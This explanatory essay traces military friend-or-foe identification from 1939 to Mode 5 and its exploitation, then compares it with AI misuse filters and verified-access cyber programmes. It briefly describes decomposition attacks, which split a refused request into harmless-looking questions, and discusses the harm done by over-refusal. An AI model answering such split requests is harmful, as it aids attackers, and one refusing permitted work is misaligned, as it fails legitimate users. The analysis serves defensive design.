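# What friendly-fire prevention technology teaches about dual-use safety features in AI

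## Friendly fire and the first attempts to prevent it

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Since the Second World War, the best-known tool against it has been identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that lets a shooter check whether an aircraft, ship or vehicle is friendly. IFF is a safety feature, meaning a component or procedure that designers add to a system to prevent harm. It is also dual-use, meaning it can be used both to protect and to harm, because a signal that protects an aircraft from its own side can also reveal it to the enemy. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build safety features too, and some of these are also dual-use.

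### How common it is

In one early case, on a foggy evening in November 1758, George Washington's detachment and another from the same British army mistook each other for the French near Loyalhanna, Pennsylvania, and exchanged fire. Between 13 and 40 men died. Washington left the incident out of his reports and wrote nothing about it for almost 30 years. Such silence is one reason nobody has a firm figure for friendly fire.

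The best-documented modern count of friendly-fire casualties comes from the 1991 Gulf War. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study requested by a committee of the US Congress, reports that friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 US combat deaths (24%) and 72 of the 467 non-fatal casualties (15%). The figures shocked people because military writers had long used a rule of thumb of 2%.

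That rule rests on weak evidence. Its most cited source, a 1982 compilation by the US Army officer Charles Shrader, gathered reports of known incidents, so it misses every case that nobody noticed or wrote down. Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly Fire*, a paper from the US Army Surgeon General's office, called the 2% figure "nonsense" and turned to casualty surveys instead. Investigators in these surveys try to establish who shot each person killed or wounded in a particular fight. James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, did this almost alone in New Georgia and Burma in 1943 and 1944, keeping a diary at the aid station and interviewing survivors once they were at rest. Sa'adah removed the plain accidents from Hopkins's cases, such as the soldier whose trigger caught on a twig, and still found that friendly fire accounted for 14% of 353 casualties. A larger team on Bougainville in 1944 attributed to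 friendly fire 12% of nearly 1,800 casualties, and 24% of the hundred or so deaths its pathologist examined.

Other evidence also puts the rate above 2%. Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* reviewed medical records from most of the century's conflicts and found that friendly fire consistently caused 10–15% of casualties. A Canadian wartime study of metal fragments from wounds, cited in The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), attributed 7–21% of Allied casualties in one operation to Allied artillery alone. In the same discussion, the military historian Christopher Lawrence calls 2% "probably low" but knows of no definitive study since the Second World War. The detailed surveys cover a handful of units, several of them in jungle, where men often did not know where they were. These surveys refute the 2% rule but do not establish a rate for every war.

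The Gulf percentage also needs careful interpretation. It was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans, and partly because the evidence was unusually good. Only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit. Shells also left evidence of who had fired them in 1942, when sailors on the cruiser *Atlanta* were surprised to find green dye in nineteen shell holes after a night battle off Guadalcanal. The US cruiser *San Francisco* used that colour to mark its own shots.

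### Why it happens

It is natural to suppose that soldiers shoot their friends because they fail to recognise them. Often that is only the end of the story. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a US Army breakdown of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, all with direct-fire weapons, the kind that a gunner aims at a target in view:

| Main cause | Share of incidents |
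|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 45% |
| Misidentification | 26% |
| Inexperience | 19% |
| Unknown | 10% |

Most incidents have several causes, so the categories overlap. In France in July 1944, eight American tanks turned right instead of left at a road junction and came upon an American anti-tank company from the direction of the German lines. The company had no reason to expect friendly tanks there and destroyed the first one. At 400 yards the defenders saw their mistake and stopped firing, but the tanks kept shooting, and one of them hit an American halftrack at 15 yards. Better map reading, a working radio link or a calmer gunner would each have prevented all of this.

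A study of 83 mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center in California, where lasers stand in for shells, examined 18 cases of friendly fire in detail. Half would not have happened if the shooter had known where the neighbouring unit was, and another third if the shooter had known the position of a stray friendly vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and only an IFF device would have been sure to prevent the incident. In a computer simulation of land combat, however, either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF eliminated friendly fire entirely. Friendly fire results from a chain of events, and interrupting that chain at any point prevents the shot. A claim that a device "could prevent" most incidents may therefore be true without showing that the device is the best thing to buy.

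### Radar and the Battle of Barking Creek

Radar made identification more urgent. It let defenders detect aircraft at long range, at night and through cloud, but early radar screens showed friendly and enemy aircraft as identical blips.

*The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) uses squadron records to reconstruct a false alarm three days after Britain entered the Second World War. At about 6.15 on the morning of 6 September 1939, a searchlight crew on the Essex coast heard an unidentified aircraft above thick fog, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent up fighters to investigate. Britain's coastal radar stations faced out to sea, and an electronic block normally suppressed any echo from the land behind them. At the Canewdon station the block had failed, so British fighters taking off inland appeared on the screen as raiders approaching from the east. Controllers launched more fighters to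 meet them, and these appeared as raiders too. In all, 116 aircraft went up, although there were no German aeroplanes over Britain that day, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Adolf Malan, leading a flight of Spitfires, saw aircraft ahead and ordered an attack. Two of his pilots, John Freeborn and Vincent Byrne, dived on two British Hurricanes flying apart from a larger formation, mistaking them for German escorts. Freeborn killed Montagu Hulton-Harrop, the first RAF fighter pilot to die in the war, and the other Hurricane pilot crash-landed. A court martial acquitted Freeborn and Byrne.

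The RAF was developing an IFF set, but its installation was badly behind schedule. Some fighters carried "pipsqueak", a clockwork device that switched the radio to a second channel for fourteen seconds in every minute so that ground stations could locate the aircraft. During those seconds the pilot could not talk to anyone. Malan testified that he had called off the attack by radio, but no one in his squadron heard him. Black suggests that pipsqueak cut him off. This is possible, but no record shows whether Malan's aircraft had the device, and even if it did, a short call at a random moment had only about one chance in four of falling into the gap. If Black is right, a device for tracking the RAF's own aircraft contributed to the death of one of its pilots.

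### From paint to transponders

Cooperative identification, which depends on the target choosing to answer or to carry a mark, began with paint and moved to radio. An interrogator is the radio set that sends the identifying question, and a transponder is the set that answers. The main steps up to 1993, as the Office of Technology Assessment tells them, were these:

| Period | Method | Difficulty |
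|---|---|---|
| First World War | National insignia on aircraft | Gunners confused Germany's Iron Cross with Britain's Union Jack, so Britain changed to roundels |
| 1937 | A switched wire along the fuselage that made the radar echo pulse | Echoes from a group of aircraft ran together, and the RAF never adopted it |
| Around 1939–1940 | Mark I and Mark II transponders, which replied on the radar's own frequency | New radars soon used too many frequencies |
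| From 1941 | Mark III, with one frequency for all IFF signals | Each radar needed a separate interrogator |
| After 1945 | Mark X, then Mark XII with encrypted questions and answers | Few US allies had adopted Mark XII by 1993 |
| 1991 | Infrared-reflective tape on vehicles in the Gulf | The tape worked only for observers with the right viewer |
| 1993 | A question-and-answer system for US ground vehicles | Still in development |

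The last row comes half a century after the first aircraft transponders. Ground forces also lagged in simpler equipment. US tanks costing millions of dollars had no compass, because a magnetic compass does not work inside 60 tons of steel. This lag mattered a good deal in the Gulf War, because 28 of the 35 Americans killed by friendly fire were in vehicles. Friendly fire brought down no aircraft in that war, partly because of better equipment and partly because the coalition controlled the sky so completely that it could adopt very restrictive rules about shooting.

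The alternative is non-cooperative identification, which identifies a target from features such as its radar echo or emissions, without its cooperation. Unlike a transponder, which can only identify friends, it can identify enemies.

### What a shooter knows, and two ways to be wrong

A shooter relies on equipment and also on knowing where friendly and enemy units are, or at least where they should be. A tank commander in a rear assembly area never thinks of firing at the dozens of armed vehicles nearby, because friendly units assemble there. IFF adds information about the specific object in the shooter's sights. Combat identification is the combination of this information with knowledge of the situation, which the shooter uses to decide whether to fire. Rules of engagement are the standing orders on when to fire, including how to treat a target that nobody can identify.

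These sources can contradict each other. In the Gulf, an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving the same way. Radio reports placed all friendly vehicles well to the rear. All of this suggested that the new vehicles were Iraqi too, but a gunner noticed on his thermal sight the hot wheels typical of American infantry vehicles and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to scouts from the neighbouring unit.

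A shooter can err by firing on a friend or by sparing an enemy. Reducing one error usually increases the other, and the right balance depends on how much harm each would do. An aircraft carrier is so valuable that in wartime its defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show otherwise. NATO's planned air defence of Europe had several layers, so pilots could give an unknown aircraft the benefit of the doubt, because an intruder that got past one layer would meet the next. Tank crews behave more like the carrier's defenders, because the tank that shoots first tends to survive and their own lives are at risk. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that stricter precautions against friendly fire reduce total losses only up to a point, beyond which hesitation lets the enemy kill more people than the precautions save.

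### The counterpart in AI

In AI, similar problems arise mostly with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A model's explanation of how a poison acts may help a doctor or a murderer. Developers therefore use refusal training, which trains a model further until it tends to decline dangerous requests. They also add separate checks. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and a misuse filter is a classifier or rule that blocks or redirects dangerous requests. Verified access limits sensitive capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

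Like the gunner, an AI filter can err in two ways, by turning away a legitimate user or by letting an attacker through. A stricter setting makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the request, whereas Hulton-Harrop had no chance to correct the mistake. But an attacker can also rephrase, with almost no effort or risk, while an enemy pilot who tests a carrier's defences may not get a second try.

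In both friendly-fire prevention and AI, people can sometimes use a safety feature to cause harm. At the Battle of Cape Esperance in October 1942, an American admiral feared that his ships were hitting each other and ordered them to flash their recognition lights. The Japanese commander had been holding back because he thought his own side was shelling him. The lights showed him that the ships were American.

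The Office of Technology Assessment expected reliable identification to permit faster attacks and artillery fire closer to friendly troops. This would be a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety feature makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. Taking more risk can be reasonable. In both world wars, infantry commanders told their men to stay close behind their own artillery barrage, even though some shells would fall short, because they expected to lose more men to enemy fire if the men hung back.

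## How question-and-answer identification works and how enemies exploited it

Aircraft IFF has followed the same sequence since the 1940s. A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves, and part of the pulse bounces back from an aircraft. Radio waves cover a mile in about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), so an echo that returns after 100 microseconds comes from an aircraft about ten miles away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The operator now sees a blip but can't tell whose aircraft it is. An interrogator, whose antenna is mounted beside the radar's and points the same way, sends a question in that direction, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Because the reply's direction and delay match those of the blip, the screen can show a mark beside it.

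The question travels in a beam, but the reply goes out in all directions. This keeps the transponder simple but lets anyone within range hear the reply. That range is long because the reply makes only one trip. A radar's energy spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so an echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while a reply weakens with the square. Doubling the distance cuts an echo to a sixteenth of its strength but a reply only to a quarter. Either side's stations can therefore follow a transponder long after they have lost the aircraft's echo.

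### From a bigger echo to a separate question

The first British set, Mark I, responded to the radar's own pulse rather than to a separate question. It amplified the pulse and sent it back on the same frequency, about 23 megahertz (MHz, or million cycles per second). A switch interrupted the amplification at regular intervals, so the blip on the radar screen kept lengthening and shrinking. Rennie Whitehead, who joined the British radar research station at Bawdsey in August 1939, during the first airborne trials, describes the set in *Memoirs of a Boffin*.

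The pilot had to adjust the set's amplification in flight. If it was too low, the radar station received no added signal. If it was too high, the set amplified its own electrical noise and broadcast it over a wide range of frequencies, interfering with the radar it was supposed to help. Radar stations received a usable signal only about half the time, so an ordinary blip could be a German aircraft or a British one with a badly adjusted set.

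A motor automatically tuned Mark II through three frequency bands in turn. According to an RAF manual, *IFF and Radar Beacons*, the set spent four seconds on the main band of the coastal radars, two on the band of the army's gun-laying radars, four on a band that included naval radars, and two on the gun-laying band again. The echo therefore swelled once every 12 seconds at a coastal station and once every 6 at a gun-laying radar. The reply pulses could be 10, 25 or 60 microseconds long, and the designers obtained six codes by varying their order. The services used only one code, in which every pulse was short, and reserved another for distress. All British aircraft with Mark II thus gave the same reply, as would an enemy aircraft with a captured set.

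Fitting the sets took improvisation. Whitehead drilled holes in tailplanes to attach antenna wires, and one Spitfire pilot sawed a slice off his aircraft's lead ballast to offset the set's weight.

Engineers had to keep building new versions of Mark II to match new radars, until Mark III gave IFF its own band, 157–187 MHz. Each radar then needed a separate interrogator, a small radar transmitter and receiver so weak that only transponders' replies showed up, not ordinary echoes. The change also meant that an enemy had only one band to learn. A Mark III transponder replied to any suitable pulse in that band, no matter who had sent it.

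### Whose transponders answered whom

Germany's main wartime transponder, the FuG 25a or Erstling, was in theory more secure than Mark III. Before take-off, ground crew inserted two mechanical keys, each of which selected one of about a thousand patterns of short and long signals. A radar operator on the ground listened to the pattern through headphones and compared it with the code for the day. This made replies hard to fake, but the Erstling could not check where a question came from. It was built to answer Freya, the main German early-warning radar, and it also answered any transmitter that imitated it.

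The British learned this by examining the set. In one common account, they worked out its design after a German night fighter landed in Scotland in 1943. Whitehead, who examined the set, gives a different account in a later chapter of *Memoirs of a Boffin*. He writes that British intelligence brought him a circuit diagram and then a brand-new set. A second set was found in a bush in southern England, thrown clear when a German pilot crashed while showing off with aerobatics. Whitehead also recalls hearing that only six of these sets existed at the time. That figure is weaker evidence than his memory of handling the equipment, because it is hard to reconcile with other accounts that put the Erstling in service from 1941.

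His knowledge led to an operation called Red Queen. The Germans were sending about sixty bombers at a time against English cities, but only about six, the pathfinders, navigated to the target and dropped flares for the rest. Two radar stations in northern France guided the pathfinders by triggering their Erstlings and measuring the distance to each. Whitehead proposed modifying British mobile radars to pick up the same replies, so that the pathfinders would appear on the screen without the clutter from the other bombers. He also had British Mosquito fighters fitted with imitation Erstlings that sent a code outside the German range, so that controllers could see the fighters and the pathfinders on one screen and tell them apart.

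The first attempt achieved little because the modified radars were covering the wrong cities. Whitehead writes that on the second attempt, the fighters destroyed every pathfinder, and more than half of the remaining bombers were lost. But he was repeating what he heard at the time, and in another version the British shot down half of the pathfinders. Whitehead dates the operation to 1943, while other accounts place it in early 1944. The accounts agree on how the trick worked and that the Germans gave up these raids within about six weeks.

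In the summer of 1944 the British took the method to Germany with Perfectos, a device carried by Mosquitos. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) defines it as a device for homing on the emissions of German identification equipment, but this definition leaves out that Perfectos first had to provoke the emissions by sending a pulse like Freya's. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Handley-Page Halifax, No.462 Sq*, a post on a military history blog, Perfectos had a range of about fifteen miles, gave the target's distance and bearing, and confirmed that the target was German. The confirmation was especially valuable because a handful of German fighters might be flying among several hundred British bombers, and the German safety feature helped Mosquito crews avoid shooting down their own side.

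German losses rose, and commanders told the night-fighter crews to keep their sets off until they were close to base. Tired crews coming in to land often forgot to switch them on again, and German anti-aircraft gunners shot down some of their planes, so Perfectos caused losses even when no Mosquito was nearby.

British planners expected the Germans to do the same to them, but there is less evidence that they did. Ordinary German radars could not have triggered British sets because the frequencies did not match. Freya normally worked near 125 MHz, and Würzburg, the radar that directed guns and searchlights, near 560 MHz. The versions of Mark II in the RAF manual covered various bands below 84 MHz and between 180 and 227 MHz, and Mark III covered 157–187 MHz. The Germans therefore had to build a special interrogator or listen for replies that British radars had triggered. German listening stations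 sometimes tracked British aircraft by their replies, but the Germans compromised Mark III only very late in the war.

Engineers knew of the danger. The American Mark IV used frequencies closer to Würzburg's, and the Allies held it back in Europe partly because a Würzburg might have set it off. Whitehead remembers Mark IV simply as an expensive failure. German radio intelligence could also learn about raids without triggering any transponders. *The Expansion of Bomber Command*, a chapter of the official history of the Canadian air force, describes how it listened to British crews testing their electronic equipment before a raid and to warnings passed to Allied shipping. By mid-afternoon it could often predict that a raid was coming that night, which squadrons would fly and what route they would take.

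The usual British precaution was to switch IFF off over enemy territory. Some bomber crews left it on because they believed it confused the searchlights. That effect is very unlikely, since no version of Mark II operated anywhere near the Würzburg radar's 560 MHz. By leaving IFF on, these crews risked detection and probably gained no protection.

Switching off the transponder was also riskier for German night fighters than for British bombers. A British bomber over Germany had few friendly guns below it, so it lost little by switching off. A German night fighter spent most of its time over German guns, and it most needed its transponder in the places where the British were using Perfectos to find it.

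### Numbering the aircraft

Mark X, which replaced Mark III after the war, sent questions at 1.03 gigahertz (GHz, or billion cycles per second) and replies at 1.09 GHz. With Mark III, one aircraft's reply could set off the transponder in a nearby aircraft, and the replies could cascade near a busy airfield. Separate frequencies prevented this, and military and civilian aircraft still use the same two.

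A Mark X question is two short pulses, and the gap between them determines what information is requested. A gap of 3 microseconds is Mode 1, 5 microseconds is Mode 2 and 8 microseconds is Mode 3. Every antenna leaks some of the question sideways, which could trigger replies from aircraft that the radar is not pointed at. Some interrogators therefore send an extra pulse in every direction except the one the antenna points in. If the transponder receives this pulse more strongly than the question, it does not reply.

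Each reply begins and ends with a framing pulse, and the two pulses are 20.3 microseconds apart. The Office of Technology Assessment repeats an oral tradition at the US Naval Research Laboratory that explains this figure. According to that tradition, the designers wanted time slots of 3 microseconds between the framing pulses, but the first components to arrive were faulty and gave 2.9, and the researchers used them rather than wait. Six slots make seven intervals of 2.9 microseconds, or 20.3 in all, and every compatible set since has had to use the same spacing.

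Later equipment fitted twelve slots into the same space. Each slot either contains a pulse or does not, so there are 2 to the power of 12, or 4,096, possible replies. Operators write them as four digits from 0 to 7. Three slots make up each digit, with values of 4, 2 and 1, and the digit is the sum of the slots that contain pulses. The reply 7654 looks like this:

| Digit | Slot worth 4 | Slot worth 2 | Slot worth 1 |
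|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | pulse | pulse | pulse |
| 6 | pulse | pulse | – |
| 5 | pulse | – | pulse |
| 4 | pulse | – | – |

The transponder sends eight pulses between the two framing pulses, ten in all. The slots of different digits alternate in the signal, but the receiver matches each slot to its digit.

With 4,096 possible replies, an aircraft's reply can identify which aircraft it is as well as mark it as friendly. Civil aviation adopted the format for this reason. Airliners use Mode 3 under the name Mode A, and air traffic controllers worldwide recognise 7700 as an emergency. However, anyone can copy these codes. The Office of Technology Assessment compares them to the American postcode 20500, which anyone can find out stands for the White House. Such codes are useful for telling friendly aircraft apart but are poor evidence that an aircraft is friendly.

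### Encrypting the question

Mark X also had the old weakness of replying to anyone who sent a question. In 1954 the United States began work on an encrypted mode, which became Mode 4 of the Mark XII system. Encryption turns a message into a form that only the holder of a secret key can produce or read. A Mode 4 question opens with four pulses that synchronise the two sets, followed by up to 32 pulses carrying encrypted information. The transponder checks this information against its own key and ignores the question if the check fails. Otherwise it answers with a group of three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays, depending on the question.

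An enemy aircraft that can detect a question but cannot decrypt it might still reply with three pulses after a random delay. With 16 possible delays, it has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the correct one. If the interrogator sends three questions and requires the correct delay each time, the chance falls to 1 in 4,096.

Questions had a different weakness, which an enemy could exploit without breaking the cipher. The enemy could record a valid question from an American interrogator and broadcast it again, and the transponder would reply because the question was correctly encrypted. The recording remained useful until the key changed, and changing a Mark XII key involved printed key lists and setting the new values in the equipment by hand.

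The remedy is to change codes so quickly that a recorded question becomes useless. In the late 1960s the US Navy flight-tested a system called TACIT, which did this automatically. Designers planned something similar for Mark XV, the intended successor to Mark XII. Each set would hold a "seed" key, from which its computer would generate a series of codes, each derived from the one before. All sets, ideally throughout the world, would change codes together, perhaps at the start of every second. They could do this without communicating, as long as they had the same seed and agreed on the time.

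Like Mode 4, which it has since replaced, Mode 5 validates each question by both key and time, so an interrogator with the right key but a wrong clock fails the check. Mode 5 can also report the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

Time-dependent codes stop an enemy from replaying a recorded signal later, but they give less protection against one who relays a question immediately. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so an automatic repeater could pick up a valid question and rebroadcast it toward a distant aircraft well within the same second. Shortening the life of each code leaves less time to relay a question, but it requires more accurate clocks in every aircraft, ship and missile battery.

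### Exploitation, spoofing and denial

The Office of Technology Assessment divides the ways of defeating an IFF system into three. Exploitation means getting information out of the system, as the British did with Perfectos. Spoofing means appearing friendly to it. Denial means preventing its owners from using it. Mark XV was to have a countermeasure for each:

| Method | What the enemy does | What Mark XV would have changed |
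|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Replays or guesses a question so that friendly aircraft reveal themselves | Codes that expire within about a second |
| Spoofing | Records or guesses a reply in order to pass as a friend | More possible replies, harder to intercept |
| Denial | Jams the signals | Longer pulses, and checks that detect a garbled message |

Several of these changes relied on spread spectrum, a technique in which the transmitter spreads a sharp pulse over a broad range of frequencies. The signal at any one frequency is then so weak that an eavesdropper has trouble separating it from background noise. A receiver that knows how the transmitter spread the pulse can recombine it. Mark XV transponders would also have adjusted the strength of each reply to the interrogator's distance, so that the reply carried no further than necessary. These measures matter because encrypting the question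 does not hide the reply. An aircraft answering a genuine friendly question still broadcasts in all directions, and an enemy receiver can take a bearing on the signal.

An attacker with modern electronics can send scores of guessed questions a second, with almost no penalty for wrong guesses. A single correct guess may reveal every friendly aircraft within range.

Jamming is cruder and harder to prevent. Military users considered Mark XII easy to jam, and an enemy with enough transmitters in the right places can jam almost any radio. How much to spend on resisting it depends on guesses about an enemy's future equipment and on whether it would be easier to bomb the jammers. Germany proposed moving IFF to the less crowded band between 2 and 4 GHz. Higher frequencies generally have a shorter range, so a few powerful jammers can't easily interfere from far away. A short range was tolerable in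 the crowded skies of central Europe but not for American forces, which had to operate worldwide.

### The off switch

The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that the most important form of denial may require no jamming, because crews turn off a system they do not trust. Several experienced pilots told its researchers that in the Vietnam War they had switched off their Mark XII sets as soon as they entered enemy airspace. Others said they had done so more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. In a war with the Soviet Union, pilots expected to switch off their sets long before reaching enemy lines.

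Pilots' testimony does not establish the popular story that North Vietnam tracked American aircraft by triggering the older Mark X, and that commanders then ordered pilots to switch it off. The pilots spoke of Mark XII, and they feared that a question from the enemy, or even from their own side, would make the transponder give them away. That fear was reasonable whether or not anyone was triggering their transponders, because American fighters in the same war carried a device, Combat Tree, that triggered North Vietnamese ones.

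Pilots turned off their Mark XII transponders even though the system had an encrypted mode. Encryption can stop a transponder from answering the enemy, but pilots cannot check from the cockpit that it is working, and the enemy can still pick up replies to friendly forces. Switching off is a sensible choice deep in enemy airspace, where a transponder protects a pilot from the few friendly forces nearby but carries an unknown risk of attracting the many hostile ones.

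A pilot who benefits from keeping the transponder silent over enemy territory has to remember to switch it back on before approaching friendly missile batteries an hour later, when tired and possibly flying a damaged aircraft. The German night-fighter crews of 1944 show how this can go wrong. Better encryption would not have helped a crew that had forgotten to turn the set on. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that the problem is not only technical and that solving it requires careful coordination among the people who use the equipment.

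### Keys and temporary allies

A system that relies on secret keys has to deliver them to everyone who needs them and keep them from everyone else. Commanders must change the keys often, because recordings and captured material stay useful to an enemy until a new key takes effect. They must also protect the keys on the way to the front. If an enemy obtains a key, every set that uses it is compromised until a new key arrives.

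The Erstling's daily codes and mechanical keys made it so complicated that it often failed to work, and German anti-aircraft crews stopped trusting it. Half a century later, some US Army air defence units in Europe complained that handling the IFF keys was so burdensome that it stifled proper training. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the keys had a fairly low level of classification and suspected that the units' attitude and motivation were part of the problem. But a safeguard that people find tiresome to practise with is weak, even if their attitude is part of the reason they find it tiresome.

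Keys are easier to distribute electronically. In a system under development in 1993, a central authority would send partial keys to regional centres and then to local computers, which would use them to generate the full keys. The partial keys would be useless to an eavesdropper, so the authority could send them by open radio. A hand-held device would load the finished keys into each interrogator and transponder. Nobody would need to know the key or carry a paper list that a spy could steal.

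Cooperative identification protects only those who can take part, which is an argument for giving the equipment and keys to every ally. But each new holder makes a leak more likely. Long-standing alliances such as NATO can spend years agreeing on standards and procedures, but the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 came together in months. It included Syria, whose army used the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis. Such an ally is among the most likely to be mistaken for an enemy and among the hardest to trust with secret equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that identification technology too sensitive to share with such partners would be of limited use, though not worthless.

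An ally can also become an enemy while shared equipment is still in use. During the Second World War, the Western Allies supplied the Soviet Union with 500 Mark III sets. Mark III remained in use into the 1950s, by which time the Soviet Union was the main potential enemy.

One way around the problem is for American forces to identify the aircraft in an area and share the results with allies over a common network. The allies can then hold their fire without having an interrogator. This protects American aircraft from the allies, but it does less for the allies' own aircraft, which still have no secure transponder to answer an American interrogator. A key that expires after a few days would limit the damage if an ally lost it, but the ally would also need equipment, which does not expire, to use the key.

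### Why half a system is worth much less than half

A cooperative system gives little benefit until almost every friendly unit in the area has it, because identification needs working equipment at both ends. If half of the shooters have interrogators and half of the friendly aircraft have transponders, and they meet at random, a friendly aircraft can identify itself in only a quarter of encounters. With nine in ten equipped at each end, the figure is still only 81%. By contrast, a radar that recognises enemy aircraft by their engines is useful to the first battery that gets one.

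Interrogators cost more than transponders, and in 1993 many American interceptors had only a transponder, so they could answer identification requests but not send them. Changing from one system to the next can also prevent friendly forces from identifying each other, because old and new sets are incompatible. In September 1943, during the Allied landings at Salerno in Italy, the British cruiser *Delhi* reported that over a month it had received replies from five different versions of IFF, and that many friendly aircraft had shown no IFF at all.

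Mark XV failed because it became too expensive to install widely. The US military had bought more than 40,000 of the older Mark XII sets, of which about 25,000 were still in use in 1993, and it expected to need at least 17,000 Mark XV sets. As the design grew more complicated, the price rose until the services could not have afforded to equip everything that needed a set. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in December 1990.

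Resistance to jamming had been one of the largest costs of Mark XV, and security against replay and spoofing a smaller one. Experts interviewed by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought that the end of the Cold War had reduced the need for jamming resistance more than the need for security. OTA concluded that the military could adopt some of the improvements without the rest. It cited the National Security Agency, which is responsible for US military codes, as saying that new encryption computers could go into existing Mark XII equipment. This would improve security without the full cost of Mark XV. Mode 5 roughly followed this approach. It is an addition to Mark XII rather than a wholly new system, and the United States and its NATO allies have been replacing Mode 4 with it since the 2010s.

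## Telling legitimate AI users from attackers

A language model developer has trouble telling legitimate users from attackers by their text, much as a radar operator has trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones by an unidentified blip. A network administrator who asks how to exploit a flaw in server software may want to test a repair, but a criminal could send the same request. A filter that uses only the text has to treat the two alike, so it either refuses the administrator or helps the criminal.

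*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. Refusing a legitimate request is an over-refusal, and answering a harmful one is an under-refusal. Under-refusals make decomposition attacks possible, in which someone splits a request that the model would refuse into ordinary-looking questions and combines the answers. Training a model to resist trick wording does not help, because the separate questions contain no trick.

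Over-refusals also cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many network defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Checking the user instead of the words

Wybitul proposes verified access. A developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and decide what proof users must provide for each. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might stay open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier then checks whether the model's answer falls into a restricted category. If it does and the user lacks the right proof, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange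 and hold the answer for review.

An identity check has a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. Wybitul expects it mainly to deter attackers and leave a trail for investigators. Even a crude system that required verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Constitutional Classifiers, an existing misuse filter, wrongly refuse about 0.5%. But the burden would be uneven, since a virologist might need verification for almost every work question.

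Wybitul also argues that developers can reduce over-refusals without loss by requiring verification only where they would otherwise refuse. Honest users gain from this, because they can either verify themselves or accept the refusal. The effect on safety depends on how good the check is, because an attacker who gets past it receives answers that a blanket refusal would have withheld.

### The current programmes

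AI developers now run cybersecurity programmes similar to the scheme Wybitul proposed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began a pilot in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started more narrowly. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations were receiving Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic has since opened access to more defenders. The table compares OpenAI's current rules with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

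| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Individuals verify their identity and register a physical security key | Individuals show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; organisations also give registration details |
| Stated purpose | Applicants may have to describe the defensive work they plan | Applicants describe their security work, with more evidence for higher tiers |
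| Permitted capabilities | Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work; Daybreak Red adds specialised models and authorised attack testing | Defense Access covers defensive work; Red Team Access adds authorised attacks; Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Logging | Approval does not exempt a customer from data retention | Anthropic retains data to detect misuse, with exemptions for some organisations |
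| Revocation | OpenAI can suspend or end access | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time |

Higher tiers have much stricter requirements. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a client reference or a redacted document from recent work. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, and it reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Organisations that already have Daybreak Red still need separate approval from OpenAI to use GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model.

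Approval alone often does not turn on the extra capabilities. In OpenAI's coding app, the user has to switch Daybreak on before making a request, and an organisation's administrator chooses which employees may do so. This limits what a careless employee or a thief can reach by accident, though a thief who knows about the switch can use it.

Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work by approved users. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has delayed the Red Team reviews. A team responding to a break-in can't wait two weeks, so it has to apply before it needs the help. Neither company's rules include figures for how many attackers the checks have stopped or how many honest applicants they have turned away, so the strictness of the requirements doesn't yet show that they work well.

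### Judging intent from the conversation

A model can also try to judge intent from what the user writes, without asking for proof of identity. This is the closest AI equivalent of non-cooperative identification.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 language models adjust their help to the user's apparent intent. They assembled 115 sets of requests on subjects such as computer intrusion, hazardous substances, fraud and privacy. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version, for 805 requests in all. The versions differ in intent but not in task or level of detail; otherwise, a model might appear to recognise malice when it was only reacting to more technical language. One language model wrote the requests, another checked them, and four human annotators reviewed the result.

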